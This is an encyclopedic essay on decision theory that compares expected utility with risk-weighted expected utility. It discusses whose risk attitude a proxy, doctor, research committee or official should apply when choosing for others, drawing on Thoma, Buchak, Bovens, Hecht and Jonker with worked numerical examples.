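# Which attitude to risk should guide choices made for other people and for society

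## What a risk attitude is and why choosing for others raises a separate question

Two people can agree on how good and how likely each possible result of a choice is and still choose differently, because one gives the bad results more weight. Decision theorists call this a difference in risk attitude. A person's risk attitude is how much weight she gives to an option's worse possible outcomes relative to its better ones, beyond the weight due to their probabilities and values. Someone choosing only for herself can act on whatever attitude she has. Doctors, parents, trustees and governments are in a harder position because other people live with the results, so they have to settle whose attitude to apply. The philosophical literature on that question is young, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

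Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2023) introduces the problem with a medical example. A patient with a life-threatening condition must choose between two treatments. Neither affects her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it at all.

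Treatment 2 loses the patient 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years on average, slightly less than Treatment 1. A risk-neutral patient, who ranks options by the probability-weighted average of their value, therefore takes Treatment 2. A risk-averse patient is willing to give up some average value to avoid bad outcomes. She may choose Treatment 1, because she gives up only a fifth of a year on average to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years. Both choices seem rationally permissible to Thoma. The usual explanation of caution doesn't apply here. People often refuse fair bets on money because a second thousand dollars would do less for them than the first, but this patient has told us that every year counts the same.

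### Concave utility and the risk function

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks options by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if she were maximising the average of some such number. The theory can represent caution only through a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before.

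The utility function needs only a slight curve to reproduce the patient's choice between the two treatments. Treatment 2 carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 18 years. If losing no years has a utility of zero, she refuses this treatment when losing 18 years has more than ten times the disutility of losing 2. By her own account it is nine times as bad, so the curve only has to raise that ratio above ten.

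But if every year is worth the same to her, a curved function can't measure how much she values years, because it mixes her valuation with her attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) illustrates the problem with two coffee drinkers. One can't tolerate more than a single cup, while the other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two, for different reasons, and expected utility theory has to give both the same kind of curve. With money, the curve also has odd consequences at larger stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum,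 however large.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, reject two common defences of the standard treatment. Some defenders doubt that people can tell how much they value outcomes without consulting their preferences among gambles. Others say that utility only describes a person's choices compactly, so it doesn't matter if it combines their attitudes to outcomes and to risk. This second defence is of little use to someone choosing for another person, because the chooser may want to respect what that person values while leaving open how much risk to take in pursuing it. The first defence also seems too strong, because health economists routinely ask people to rate states of health, or to trade years in poor health for fewer years in good health, without using gambles. They use the answers to compute quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), a scale on which losing two is meant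 to be twice as bad as losing one.

The main alternative gives risk attitude a function of its own. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises the best-known version, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), which builds on earlier work by the economist John Quiggin. A chooser starts from the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that. She then adds each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that far. With outcomes $o_1, \dots, o_n$ ordered from worst to best:

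$$\mathrm{REU} = u(o_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\Big(\sum_{j=i}^{n} p(o_j)\Big)\,\big(u(o_i) - u(o_{i-1})\big)$$

Here $u$ is utility, which can go back to measuring value alone, $p$ is probability, and $r$ is the risk function, which turns the probability of doing at least so well into a decision weight. It must give weight 0 to a benefit with no chance of arriving and weight 1 to a certain one, and it must never fall as the probability rises. If $r(p) = p$ the formula reduces to expected utility and the chooser is neutral. If $r$ is convex, as $r(p) = p^2$ is, she gives less than proportional weight to benefits that arrive only with luck, and she is cautious. (The vocabulary is a small trap: a cautious person has a concave utility function in one theory and a convex risk function in the other.)

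Suppose the patient's utility equals life-years and $r(p) = p^2$. The worst outcome of Treatment 2 is −18, and she has a 0.9 chance of doing 18 years better, which she weights at 0.81. Treatment 2 therefore scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, against −2 for Treatment 1, so she refuses Treatment 2. She is quite cautious, since she would accept a certain loss of up to 3.42 years to avoid a gamble that loses 1.8 years on average. A much less cautious patient would also refuse Treatment 2, as long as she weights the 0.9 chance below about 0.889.

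In Buchak's own illustration, which has more steps, someone with a dull, secure job (utility 4) considers joining a start-up, which has a 20% chance of utility 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The average is 4.01, so a risk-neutral person narrowly prefers to join. For a second person with the same utilities but $r(p) = p^2$, the start-up scores 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or 3.10, so this person keeps the secure job. For a third person, also with the same utilities but with $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$, which favours long shots, the start-up scores 4.88, so this person joins.

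Stefánsson and Bradley offer a third account, in which people care about chances themselves, so a patient can dislike running a 10% risk of losing 18 years even if she ends up losing none. Her attitude to risk is then part of what she wants, whereas for Buchak it is how she pursues what she wants. This difference affects whether anyone choosing for her has to respect that attitude.

### Does rationality allow more than one attitude?

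The simplest case for neutrality, as Wolfgang Schwarz puts it in the course notes *Risk*, is that a sensible rule should consider every possible outcome and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Buchak agrees that every outcome should count but disputes the proportional weighting. A person who knows how good and how likely the outcomes are must still combine these into a single verdict on the option, and a probability-weighted average is only one way to do so. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017), Buchak finds no reason to privilege it over the others. On this view, rationality does demand that a better result in any possible case count in an option's favour. Accordingly, as Easwaran (2026) shows in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, as long as $r$ always rises with probability, a person who follows REU never prefers a gamble that gives her a lower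 chance of reaching some level of utility and no higher chance of reaching any other.

People's actual preferences supply a second argument. The economist Maurice Allais described the classic case in 1953. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring the certain million requires 0.11 *u*($1m) to exceed 0.10 *u*($5m) + 0.01 *u*($0), and preferring the 10% chance of $5 million requires the reverse. A risk function can accommodate both preferences. Suppose someone values getting nothing at 0, $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2, and let $r(p) = p^2$. The certain million scores 1 against 0.9901 for the gamble, while the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02 against 0.0121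 for the 11% chance of $1 million.

Buchak holds that an attitude to risk can be consistent without being reasonable. A woman who never leaves home because she might have a car accident may be consistent, but she gives the worst case too much importance and misses many good things. The range of reasonable attitudes is wide and has blurred edges, with the most risk-averse reasonable attitude somewhere near one edge.

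The orthodox reply is that it may be fine to be cautious about money or years of life, but that one should be risk-neutral about value itself. If utility measures how good outcomes are for a person, then maximising expected utility is the same as being neutral about value, and a patient who refuses Treatment 2 has either made a mistake or left something out of her description of the outcomes. Perhaps she would bitterly regret having passed up the safe option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a common response to Allais, since the conflict with expected utility disappears once regret is counted as part of the outcome. In the treatment case, a neutral patient would refuse the gamble only if regret added the equivalent of more than 2 further lost years to the 18. Some patients may feel that strongly, though it seems doubtful that everyone who prefers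 Treatment 1 does. The more general worry is that any pattern of choice can be made to fit the theory by redescribing the outcomes, in which case the theory no longer rules anything out.

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern does not establish neutrality about value either, so neutrality is a substantive claim that needs its own argument. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, calls the inference from the theorem to neutrality "badly mistaken", since the utility in the theorem can be concave in value and is therefore compatible with any amount of ordinary caution. The concession is telling because Zhao goes on to defend neutrality in moral choices, using a separate argument about long series of decisions.

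Critics also object to the rivals of expected utility theory, because people who follow rules like REU may turn down free information or make plans that they later abandon. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree that expected utility theory is too restrictive, but they object that REU allows a person who is indifferent between two options to care whether a coin toss decides between them. So the formal theory of risk attitudes is unsettled. But a growing number of decision theorists accept that there is more than one rational attitude to risk, and this claim does not depend on REU in particular.

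### Choosing for someone else

Suppose that it is true, and that the patient is unconscious, so her brother has to decide. Thoma simplifies the case to isolate the question of whose attitude to risk he should follow. The brother knows how his sister values the possible outcomes and accepts her valuation, and they agree on the probabilities. He also knows that, given her attitude to risk, she would take Treatment 1, whereas he would take Treatment 2 if his own life were at stake. The values and probabilities do not determine which treatment he should choose for her, although writers on such decisions often treat them as the whole problem.

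Thoma distinguishes three kinds of answer. On the *permissive* view, the chooser may apply any rationally permissible attitude, including his own, so he may pick Treatment 2. On a *required* view, everyone must use one particular attitude when choosing for others, regardless of their own attitude or the patient's. If that attitude is neutrality, he must pick Treatment 2, and if it is the most cautious reasonable attitude, he must pick Treatment 1. On the *deferential* view, he should practise deference, which means choosing for someone with that person's own risk attitude. He should therefore pick Treatment 1, as the patient would.

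A cautious requirement and deference agree here only because the sister is cautious. If she had been the bolder of the two, deference would have required her brother to choose Treatment 2 for her, and the cautious requirement would have overridden her attitude. Other positions are mixed, such as Buchak's view that we should defer to the person's attitude when we know it and otherwise use the most cautious reasonable one. For people who think that only risk neutrality is rational, the permissive view becomes a requirement of neutrality, but they still have to decide whether to override a patient whose caution they consider irrational.

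The right answer may depend on what "choosing for" someone involves. The brother is a proxy, making a decision that would ordinarily be his sister's, and she may even have left him instructions. An official who decides which treatments a health service will fund affects thousands of patients, but none of them ever had the power to make that decision. Thoma suggests that the duty to defer may well be stronger for the proxy. The official also has a practical difficulty, because the patients will not all have the same attitude to risk. Health economists often avoid this difficulty by measuring QALYs without reference to risk and then maximising the average, which treats every patient as risk-neutral whether or not she is.

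An official who does want to defer to the people affected can naturally follow ex ante Pareto, the principle that if they all prefer one gamble before anyone knows its result, society should prefer it too. Statewise dominance is the principle that a chooser should prefer an option whose outcome is better whatever happens, and it seems at least as hard to give up. Thoma reports results by Simon Blessenohl and others showing that the two principles can conflict when the people affected are not all risk-neutral. An official who follows a unanimous preference may then have to choose an option that is certain to turn out worse than another.

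## The chooser's own attitude or that of the person affected

When only one person is affected, unanimity cannot lead to a result that is certain to be worse, so the conflict officials face does not arise. This makes the unconscious patient and her brother a good case for comparing the chooser's attitude with that of the person affected. Philosophers' intuitions about such cases differ. Buchak finds it intuitive to defer to the person's attitude when it is known. Luc Bovens finds it perfectly reasonable to be more cautious on someone's behalf than that person would be, even if the person is fully informed and ideally rational. Thoma quotes both in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* and concludes that appeals to intuition are of little help.

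### The argument from responsibility

Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, starts from the way good people react when a gamble goes badly. Someone who gambles with her own health and loses can take responsibility for the result, but she would find it harder to get over having gambled and lost with somebody else's health. Bovens thinks this difference makes extra caution permissible when choosing for others. The chooser can tell the person affected that he understands why she wants to take the risk, and that he might take it in her place, but that he can't let such a bad outcome happen "on my watch". Bovens doesn't think the extra caution is obligatory, so a brother who chooses for his bold sister does nothing wrong if he takes the risk she wants.

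The chooser adds this caution to whatever caution the person already has. Bovens assumes that the utilities already reflect her own attitude to risk, so she is indifferent between a certain 10 and an even chance of 16 or 4. The chooser may value the gamble at less than 10. Bovens, in *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others*, uses this formula for its value to the chooser:

$$\Big(\sum_{j} p_j\, x_j^{\,1-\beta}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\beta}}$$

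Here $x_j$ is the utility of outcome $j$, $p_j$ is its probability, and $\beta$ measures the extra caution. The parameter $\beta$ can be zero or any positive number, but $\beta = 1$ needs a separate formula. At $\beta = 0$ the chooser agrees with her that the gamble is worth 10. At $\beta = 1/2$ it is worth $(\tfrac12\sqrt{16} + \tfrac12\sqrt{4})^2 = 9$, and as $\beta$ grows the value falls towards 4, the utility of the worst outcome.

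Bovens applies the idea to childbirth. The economists Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that obstetricians perform unscheduled caesarean sections more often on mothers who are not doctors than on mothers who are. On Bovens's charitable reading, the obstetrician carries out a doctor-mother's own decision, but makes the decision for other mothers and chooses more cautiously. Suppose a vaginal birth has a 2/3 chance of going well (utility 1) and a 1/3 chance of ending in death (utility 0), while a caesarean is certain to give a utility slightly below 2/3. A fully informed mother would narrowly decline the caesarean. An obstetrician with $\beta = 1/2$ values the vaginal birth at only $(2/3)^2$, or about 0.44, and so operates.

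The childbirth data are weak evidence that obstetricians reason this way. Caesareans pay better than vaginal births, and mothers who are doctors are harder to talk into an unnecessary one. Bovens acknowledges that the gap disappears in hospitals that pay obstetricians a fixed salary, which favours the financial explanation. Obstetricians may also be more cautious with mothers who aren't doctors because they know less about those mothers' attitudes to risk. And the charitable reading partly supports deference, because an obstetrician who acts as a fiduciary for the doctor-mother adopts her attitude. The permission to be more cautious then covers only people who really make the decision themselves, and it isn't clear that a brother standing in for his sister does.

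### Only caution, or daring as well?

Thoma asks why the argument should favour caution in particular. If the chooser's distress matters in itself, it belongs among the outcomes, and he is no longer choosing purely on her behalf. So the distress must instead be a sign that the attitude to risk is his to decide. But then it's unclear why he may be more cautious than she is but never bolder. Thoma adapts an argument by Lisa Hecht about people who lack a minimally decent life. A chooser might say that he can't let such a person go without even the chance of one on his watch.

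Suppose that a minimally decent life begins at a utility of 50. The safe option leaves a ward at 40 for certain, while a gamble offers a 30% chance of 60 and a 70% chance of 20, an average of only 32. Yet a guardian who chooses the safe option guarantees that the ward will live below the threshold. Bovens could reply that good people feel worse about causing a loss than about failing to secure a gain. That may usually be true, but this guardian has to answer for the safe choice too. The argument seems to support caution when the safe option is acceptable, but it can support taking a risk when the safe option isn't.

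Bovens gives another reason for caution, which doesn't depend on the chooser's feelings, in a reply to Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. They describe parents deciding whether to move to the town or the country when there is an even chance that their child will turn out to be disabled. A disabled child would have a utility of 0.1 in town and 0 in the country, and a healthy child 0.8 in town and 1 in the country. The country is better on average, at 0.5 against 0.45, so a rational and well-informed child would choose it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parents should too. Bovens would let them choose the town, because if they chose the country and the child turned out to be disabled, she could complain that they should have given that possibility more weight. A chooser with $\beta = 1/2$ values the town at about 0.37 and the country at 0.25.

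This makes caution a kind of fairness among the people the child might become. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept such a complaint from the disabled child only when an actual sibling has gained from the move at her expense. Bovens sees no reason to give less weight to a comparison with the healthy child she might have been. But her complaint does seem weaker if she would have chosen the country herself. Buchak also compares risk-taking to a distribution among a person's possible future selves, but holds that each person may decide that distribution for herself.

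### Can a bad bet be good for someone?

The first argument for deference is that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are in her interest. Trials of possible cures for HIV are the best-developed example. Standard antiretroviral drugs already control the infection, although they have burdens and costs. Henderson, Peay and colleagues (2017) explain in *Addressing the Conundrum of Risk/Benefit Assessment* that early trials of a cure, especially those in which participants stop taking these drugs, offer little chance of medical benefit and carry uncertain and possibly high risks. This raises the questions of why people volunteer and whether researchers should let them.

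Buchak (2016), in *Why high-risk, non-expected-utility-maximizing gambles can be rational and beneficial*, separates several possible reasons for volunteering for a trial. A volunteer may care about contributing to research, so even a failed trial has some value to him. He may mistakenly overestimate the chance of a cure. Or he may be risk-inclined, Buchak's term for someone who gives better outcomes more than proportional weight. A risk-inclined person has a concave risk function and can rationally prefer a gamble with lower expected utility if it offers a small chance of something very good.

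Suppose a trial has a 10% chance of improving a volunteer's life by 10 units and a 90% chance of making it 1.5 units worse, for an average loss of 0.35 units. Buchak's example of a risk-inclined person gives the best 10% of outcomes a weight of 0.2. The trial is worth −1.5 + 0.2 × 11.5 = 0.8 to him, so he prefers it to staying as he is. Buchak's cautious person gives the same 10% a weight of 0.01, so the trial is worth about −1.39 to her.

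Buchak argues that when each option could turn out better than the other, there is no fact about which is in a person's interest apart from his attitude to risk. A trial with negative expected utility can therefore be good for a risk-inclined volunteer, which is a stronger claim than that he has a right to make a bad bet. A trial with positive expected utility can likewise be bad for a cautious volunteer, so deferring to volunteers' attitudes also protects them from gambles that a risk-neutral reviewer would approve.

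This would change what research ethics committees do. A committee may now ask whether a hypothetical reasonable person would accept a trial's balance of risks and benefits. Buchak wants it to ask whether *some* reasonable people would take part, and wants researchers to then screen out volunteers too cautious for the trial. BMJ's *Risks, Benefits, and Taking Participants’ Values Seriously* (2019) gives a similar account of the committee's job. Research is complicated, so expert reviewers can protect people from joining a trial that makes no sense given their own values, but they shouldn't try to correct those values.

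Screening requires a way to tell boldness from error. Buchak suggests asking volunteers about hypothetical medical gambles rather than monetary ones, since people often take different attitudes to risks with money and risks with health. Suppose two people don't know whether they have HIV. A treatment would reduce the number of pills they need if they have it, but would give them flu-like symptoms if they don't. Each outcome is as good or bad for one person as for the other. If one would accept at most two weeks of symptoms and the other at most two months, the second is more cautious, because he would give up more if he doesn't have HIV for the same improvement if he does. Buchak concedes that a full set of such questions may be cumbersome.

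Some people feel that we may make things safer for others than they would like, but may not expose them to risks that we wouldn't take ourselves. Buchak replies that this ignores the possible benefits of taking a risk. Keeping a willing volunteer out of a trial removes the chance of a good result along with the chance of a bad one, and preventing the bad result doesn't justify this when the volunteer wants to take the gamble. A doctor can use medical evidence to judge how likely each result is, but once the volunteer understands that too, the doctor has no further expertise about whether the gamble is worth taking.

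However, the HIV case supports less than full deference, because the volunteer decides for himself and the committee only has to let him. It doesn't show that a proxy must enter an unconscious man in a trial because he would have liked the odds. Thoma also reports that Buchak and Jacob Nebel now propose a different account of interests. On this account, when reasonable attitudes to risk lead to different rankings of two gambles, it is indeterminate which is better for a person, whatever her own attitude. If that is right, the brother can't appeal to his sister's interests to settle which treatment to choose, and deference needs another justification.

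### Overriding someone's attitude as paternalism

The other main argument is that respect for a person's autonomy requires us to choose as she would, perhaps unless her choice clearly goes against her interests. On this view the brother wrongs his sister by substituting his own attitude, even if his choice is no worse for her. The argument is strongest for a proxy with instructions, who by agreeing to act seems to take on an obligation to follow them. Courts have a related standard, substituted judgment, under which a proxy must decide as the patient would have. For officials, Thoma mentions a different reason, the liberal principle that the state should stay neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life.

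Hecht calls non-deference objectionably paternalistic. That charge fits a doctor who thinks the volunteer is too reckless for his own good, but it doesn't quite fit Bovens's chooser, who accepts that the person affected is being reasonable and doesn't claim to know better, but refuses because he couldn't live with the result. The person affected can still object that he is using his own conscience to decide what happens to her body, and this seems at least as serious a complaint as paternalism.

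But autonomy doesn't give people authority over everything a proxy does for them. In Thoma's example, a shopper takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces out of habit. Someone shopping for her shows no disrespect by taking the one on the right. The argument from autonomy therefore works only if an attitude to risk matters more than a habit like this, and that depends on what kind of attitude it is.

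### Do people value chances for their own sake?

Buchak thinks an attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing ends, and she treats the risk function as neither a belief nor a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley object in *What is Risk Aversion?* that this misdescribes cautious people. They imagine Bob, who values every dollar equally but prefers $5 for certain to a gamble worth $5 on average. Bob wants the world to be one where he has the $5, and he'll try to make it so by turning down bets and hedging the ones he has. Buchak accepts that a desire is an attitude we try to make the world fit. By that standard, Stefánsson and Bradley argue, Bob's caution is a desire about how chances are spread over possible outcomes.

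Paul Weirich also thinks that people can care about risk for its own sake. On his account, a gamble's value as a means to good outcomes is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, but a rational person may also dislike its riskiness and count that against it. He allows different degrees of dislike but rules out a liking for risk. A follower of Weirich could therefore defer to the cautious patient, but would have to regard the risk-inclined HIV volunteer as irrational.

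Thoma asks whether the brother would have deprived his sister of anything if he had ignored her caution, picked Treatment 2 and been lucky, so that she lost no years of life, whereas Treatment 1 would have cost her two. If her attitude to risk was only a way of pursuing more years of life, he wouldn't have. She would have chosen differently, but she got everything she wanted. If she cared about the chances themselves, he would have deprived her of something, because for a while she ran a risk that she wanted to avoid. Stefánsson and Bradley's *How Valuable are Chances?* discusses the general principle behind the first answer under the name Chance Neutrality. It holds that once we take as given whether something happens, how likely it was shouldn't matter to us.

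The sister may well be angry when she wakes up, but her anger wouldn't show which of the two accounts is right. She could be angry at having run the risk, or at her brother for ignoring what he knew she would have chosen. The second complaint is about his authority to choose for her, and she could make it even if she didn't care about the risk itself.

If people do value chances for their own sake, the reasons for deferring to a patient's judgement about pain or mobility also support deferring to her attitude to risk. Perhaps getting what she values is what makes her life go well, or her values are the best evidence of what does, or we owe her respect. Each of these reasons applies as much to her desires about chances as to her desires about outcomes.

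If her attitude to risk is only a way of pursuing her ends, the reasons for deferring to it that concern her good no longer apply. She wants more years of life, and her brother can reasonably pursue that for her by choosing Treatment 2. Only respect for her as a decision-maker could still require him to defer, and he would need a reason to think that this respect extends to her choice of means.

One answer is that a person's attitude to risk is a kind of intention. Dylan Murray and Lara Buchak argue in *Risk and motivation* (2019) that it is best understood as a policy she adopts for weighing her desires or reasons. Values and probabilities don't settle most everyday decisions, so she needs some such policy in order to act. This makes her attitude much more important than a mere habit. But Thoma doubts that it binds anyone else. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning, the pressure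 to stick to one's policies comes from the aim of governing oneself, and if her brother chooses for her, he isn't governing himself. If she had told him her policy and he had agreed to act on it, he would be bound only because he had agreed.

Another answer is that caution or daring can be central to someone's character and sense of who she is. But she may not want her representatives to share that attitude. Thoma points out that a cautious person might tolerate or even welcome someone more daring acting for her. A timid employee, for example, may hire a negotiator because he is tougher than she is. This suggests asking which attitude a person would want her proxy to use, which may differ from her own, though many patients will never have thought about it.

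The same person may have both kinds of attitude, and Thoma expects them to be hard to tell apart in practice. The brother probably can't find out whether his sister cares about chances in themselves. If her caution is only a way of pursuing her ends, it is a reasonable way, and he doesn't fail her by following it. If she does care about the chances, overriding her caution takes away something she values, even when the gamble pays off. Deferring to her known attitude is therefore safer, as long as she is the only person affected. Bovens's point about the chooser's conscience still counts against deferring, but a brother who can't bear to run a risk that his sister would want can often ask someone else to decide.

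## The most cautious reasonable attitude as the default

The brother in the earlier example knew his sister's attitude to risk. People who choose for strangers usually don't know the strangers' attitudes, so they can't defer to them. Buchak and Bovens disagree about what to do when the chooser knows the other person's attitude, but they agree that a chooser who doesn't know it should err on the side of caution. Under Buchak's Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person uses that person's attitude to risk if she knows it. If she doesn't, she assumes that he has "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason", meaning the most cautious attitude that a reasonable person could hold.

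Buchak doesn't settle whether the chooser needs to know the other person's attitude to risk in general, his attitude to this kind of risk or his preference in this very case. These can differ, since a man may be careful with his savings and reckless on skis. Buchak also doesn't settle whether knowing his preference is enough to justify a riskier choice, or whether he has to consent to it.

### Heat or ice

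In Buchak's main example, an acquaintance hurts his shoulder and is in moderate pain. He is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but would cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm but would mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself. Buchak thinks you should still choose ice for him, because you can't expose him to a risk that you aren't sure he would take. If you used heat, you could be criticized even if he turned out to have a spasm and would have chosen heat himself.

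Buchak gives no figures for the example, but some illustrative levels of welfare show how the rule works:

| | Muscle spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | relief (12) | intense pain (0) |
| Ice | moderate pain (4) | mild pain (6) |

At even odds, heat averages 6 and ice averages 5, so a risk-neutral chooser uses heat. A chooser who follows REU and gives the better half of the possibilities a weight of only 1/6 uses ice, because heat scores 0 + 1/6 × 12 = 2 and ice scores 4 + 1/6 × 2 = 4.33.

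The weight of 1/6 comes from a rough guess about how cautious a reasonable person can be. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, suggests that a reasonable person could care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. As Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, this means that the risk function has $r(0.5) = 1/6$, because the weights of the two halves sum to 1. Buchak calls the numbers "very speculative" and accepts that most people are much less cautious.

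For odds other than even, we need the rest of the risk function. Buchak's climate essay uses $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, which gives a weight of about 0.18 at even odds, close to 1/6. A chooser with this function would use heat if the chance of a pulled muscle were below about 35%. A risk-neutral chooser would use heat below about 57%, so the two disagree only between those figures. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, would require ice however unlikely a pulled muscle was. Buchak considers maximin unreasonable because it gives weight only to the worst case.

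### Why should caution be the default?

Suppose you are buying the same man an ice cream and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla. Buchak thinks you can choose arbitrarily or for a very weak reason, such as a vague memory that he once had vanilla. If you learned that most people prefer chocolate, you could reasonably buy chocolate on that basis. But learning that most people would use heat on their shoulders shouldn't sway you if you also knew that a sizeable minority wouldn't. Someone might object that there is a default flavour too, because people who dislike chocolate dislike it more than others dislike vanilla. Buchak replies that chocolate is then the risky flavour, and the ordinary preference for caution explains why you should buy vanilla.

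A lot then depends on how much evidence counts as knowing someone's attitude. Buchak allows that facts such as a person's age or nationality might sometimes be enough. But if a chooser's evidence falls just short of justifying the belief that someone is bold, she has to treat him as extremely cautious, though slightly better evidence would let her treat him as bold. In her climate essay, Buchak criticizes the Precautionary Principle, a rule that requires serious measures against any serious harm we can't rule out, for a similar jump. A gradual version of the Risk Principle would avoid the jump, but only by giving some weight to what the majority would do.

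Buchak's deeper reason for the default is that the chooser owes the man an explanation whenever the other option would have turned out better. If she uses ice and he has a spasm, he ends up at 4 instead of the 12 he would have had with heat, a loss of 8. If she uses heat and he has a pulled muscle, he ends up at 0 instead of the 6 he would have had with ice, a loss of 6. A neutral chooser would therefore use heat at even odds. But Buchak holds that worse results need a stronger defence. A man in moderate pain can accept the explanation that heat might have left him in agony, but it would sound irresponsible to tell a man in agony that ice might have left him in moderate pain.

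This explanation also rules out maximin, because even someone who ends up fairly well off deserves some justification for not getting something better. If the man wanted to take the gamble, the chooser can also answer that the risk was worth it to him. If she can't say that, she should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Some people would accept less justification for a bad result than this attitude requires, but nobody could reasonably ask for more.

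### Is too much caution blameless?

Thoma objects in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that this doesn't explain why people can fault a chooser for taking too much risk but not for being too cautious. If the man has a spasm and gets ice, he stays in pain that heat would have relieved, and he might gladly have taken the chance.

Buchak admits she has no explanation and appeals to ordinary practice. If a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken, she needs everyone's permission to drive anyway, but she doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that everyone would have preferred to go without them. The example seems right, but caution does little harm in it. If the delay made a passenger miss the last flight to see her dying father, she might well complain that nobody had asked her.

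The shoulder example can also count against the default. Suppose one man has the most cautious reasonable attitude, with $r(0.5) = 1/6$, and another is bold, with $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$. A gamble's REU score is also the certain level of welfare that a person would find as good as the gamble, so we can compare how much each man loses when the chooser guesses his attitude wrong. The cautious man values ice at 4.33 and heat at 2, so he loses 2.33 if he gets heat. The bold man values heat at about 8.49 and ice at about 5.41, so he loses about 3.07 if he gets ice. Judged by each man's own attitude to risk, the bold man therefore loses more from being treated as cautious than the cautious man loses from being treated as bold. This matters especially for Buchak, who argued in the case of HIV trials that a person's attitude to risk helps determine which gambles are good for him.

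Buchak could reply that the chooser owes her explanation to a man who is actually in agony or moderate pain, and that his earlier view of the gamble doesn't change how bad the pain is. But when the chooser knows his earlier view, it settles what she should do. Zhou (2026), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others*, relaxes the default. He lets someone who makes an occasional decision for a few people use any rational attitude, but requires caution if the decision affects many. You could then use heat on the acquaintance's shoulder, but if it went badly, you could say little to justify it to him except that you don't mind risk yourself.

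Thoma reports that Buchak later defended the default by appealing, as Bovens does in the case of the disabled child, to fairness among the people someone might turn out to be. Thoma objects that the man's possible selves exist whether or not the chooser knows his attitude, so concern for the worst off of them should make her cautious even when she knows that he is bold. Buchak can reply that the trade-off between these selves is his to decide. That would explain why the chooser needs some default, but it wouldn't yet show that the default should be so cautious. Buchak (2026) now argues that choosing for another person under risk is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across people, and uses this connection to develop a general scheme, with several possible versions, for both known and unknown attitudes.

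### People who have little to lose

The default is hardest to accept when the cautious option is terrible. Hecht (2020), in *Benevolent Risk-taking*, asks whether a chooser may take a long shot for someone who is below some threshold of welfare, if nothing else could bring him up to it. The Risk Principle will often forbid this. The ward from the previous section stays at 40 if his guardian plays safe. If his guardian gambles, he has a 30% chance of 60 and otherwise drops to 20. With $r(p) = p^{2.5}$, the gamble scores only about 22. The chance of 60 would have to reach about 76% before the Risk Principle allowed the gamble, whereas a risk-neutral guardian would need 50%.

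A defender of the principle might say that reaching a decent life may matter so much that 60 is too low a figure for it. But the good outcome would have to be worth about 426 on the same scale to make a 30% chance of it good enough for the cautious guardian. The defender can't easily say instead that even cautious people become bold when they are desperate. In REU the weights depend only on the probabilities and the order of the outcomes, so how bad the safe option is can make a difference only through the utilities.

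In *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, Hecht judges such a gamble by whether the chooser can justify it in a way that the person could accept however it turned out. Hecht thinks this is easier when the chooser and the person affected are both vulnerable and have only bad options. The ward's guardian would probably fail the test, because the gamble has a 70% chance of halving what the ward already has. The guardian's justification would be much stronger if playing safe would leave the ward at 22. The ward would then have almost nothing to lose, and the guardian could truthfully tell him that the gamble was his only chance of a decent life.

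Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, draws the opposite lesson from vulnerability. He writes about companies and aid agencies whose decisions expose poor people to risk, such as a factory owner deciding whether to build one emergency exit or two. Ideally, the people at risk take part in the decision and bring their own attitudes to it. If they can't, or if their participation would be unreliable, Jonker proposes a Vulnerability Veto. If two options have the same expected effect on well-being, the decision-maker must choose the one with the better worst case for the vulnerable. A single bad shock can trap people near the poverty line in lasting poverty, which narrows their choices.

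Asking people about their attitudes to risk may not help, because they can have reasons to misreport them. Seasonal workers competing for jobs may act bolder than they are, and a village that needs money may play down its fears about a dam to make the project more attractive to a donor. A bold person may also claim to be cautious to get extra medicine that he can sell. A decision-maker who hears that poor people are willing to gamble may thus not know their real attitude, and the Risk Principle then still requires caution. Jonker notes that the veto is compatible with Buchak's rule but applies more narrowly. It is also weaker, since a higher average or some other good reason can justify the option with the worse worst case.

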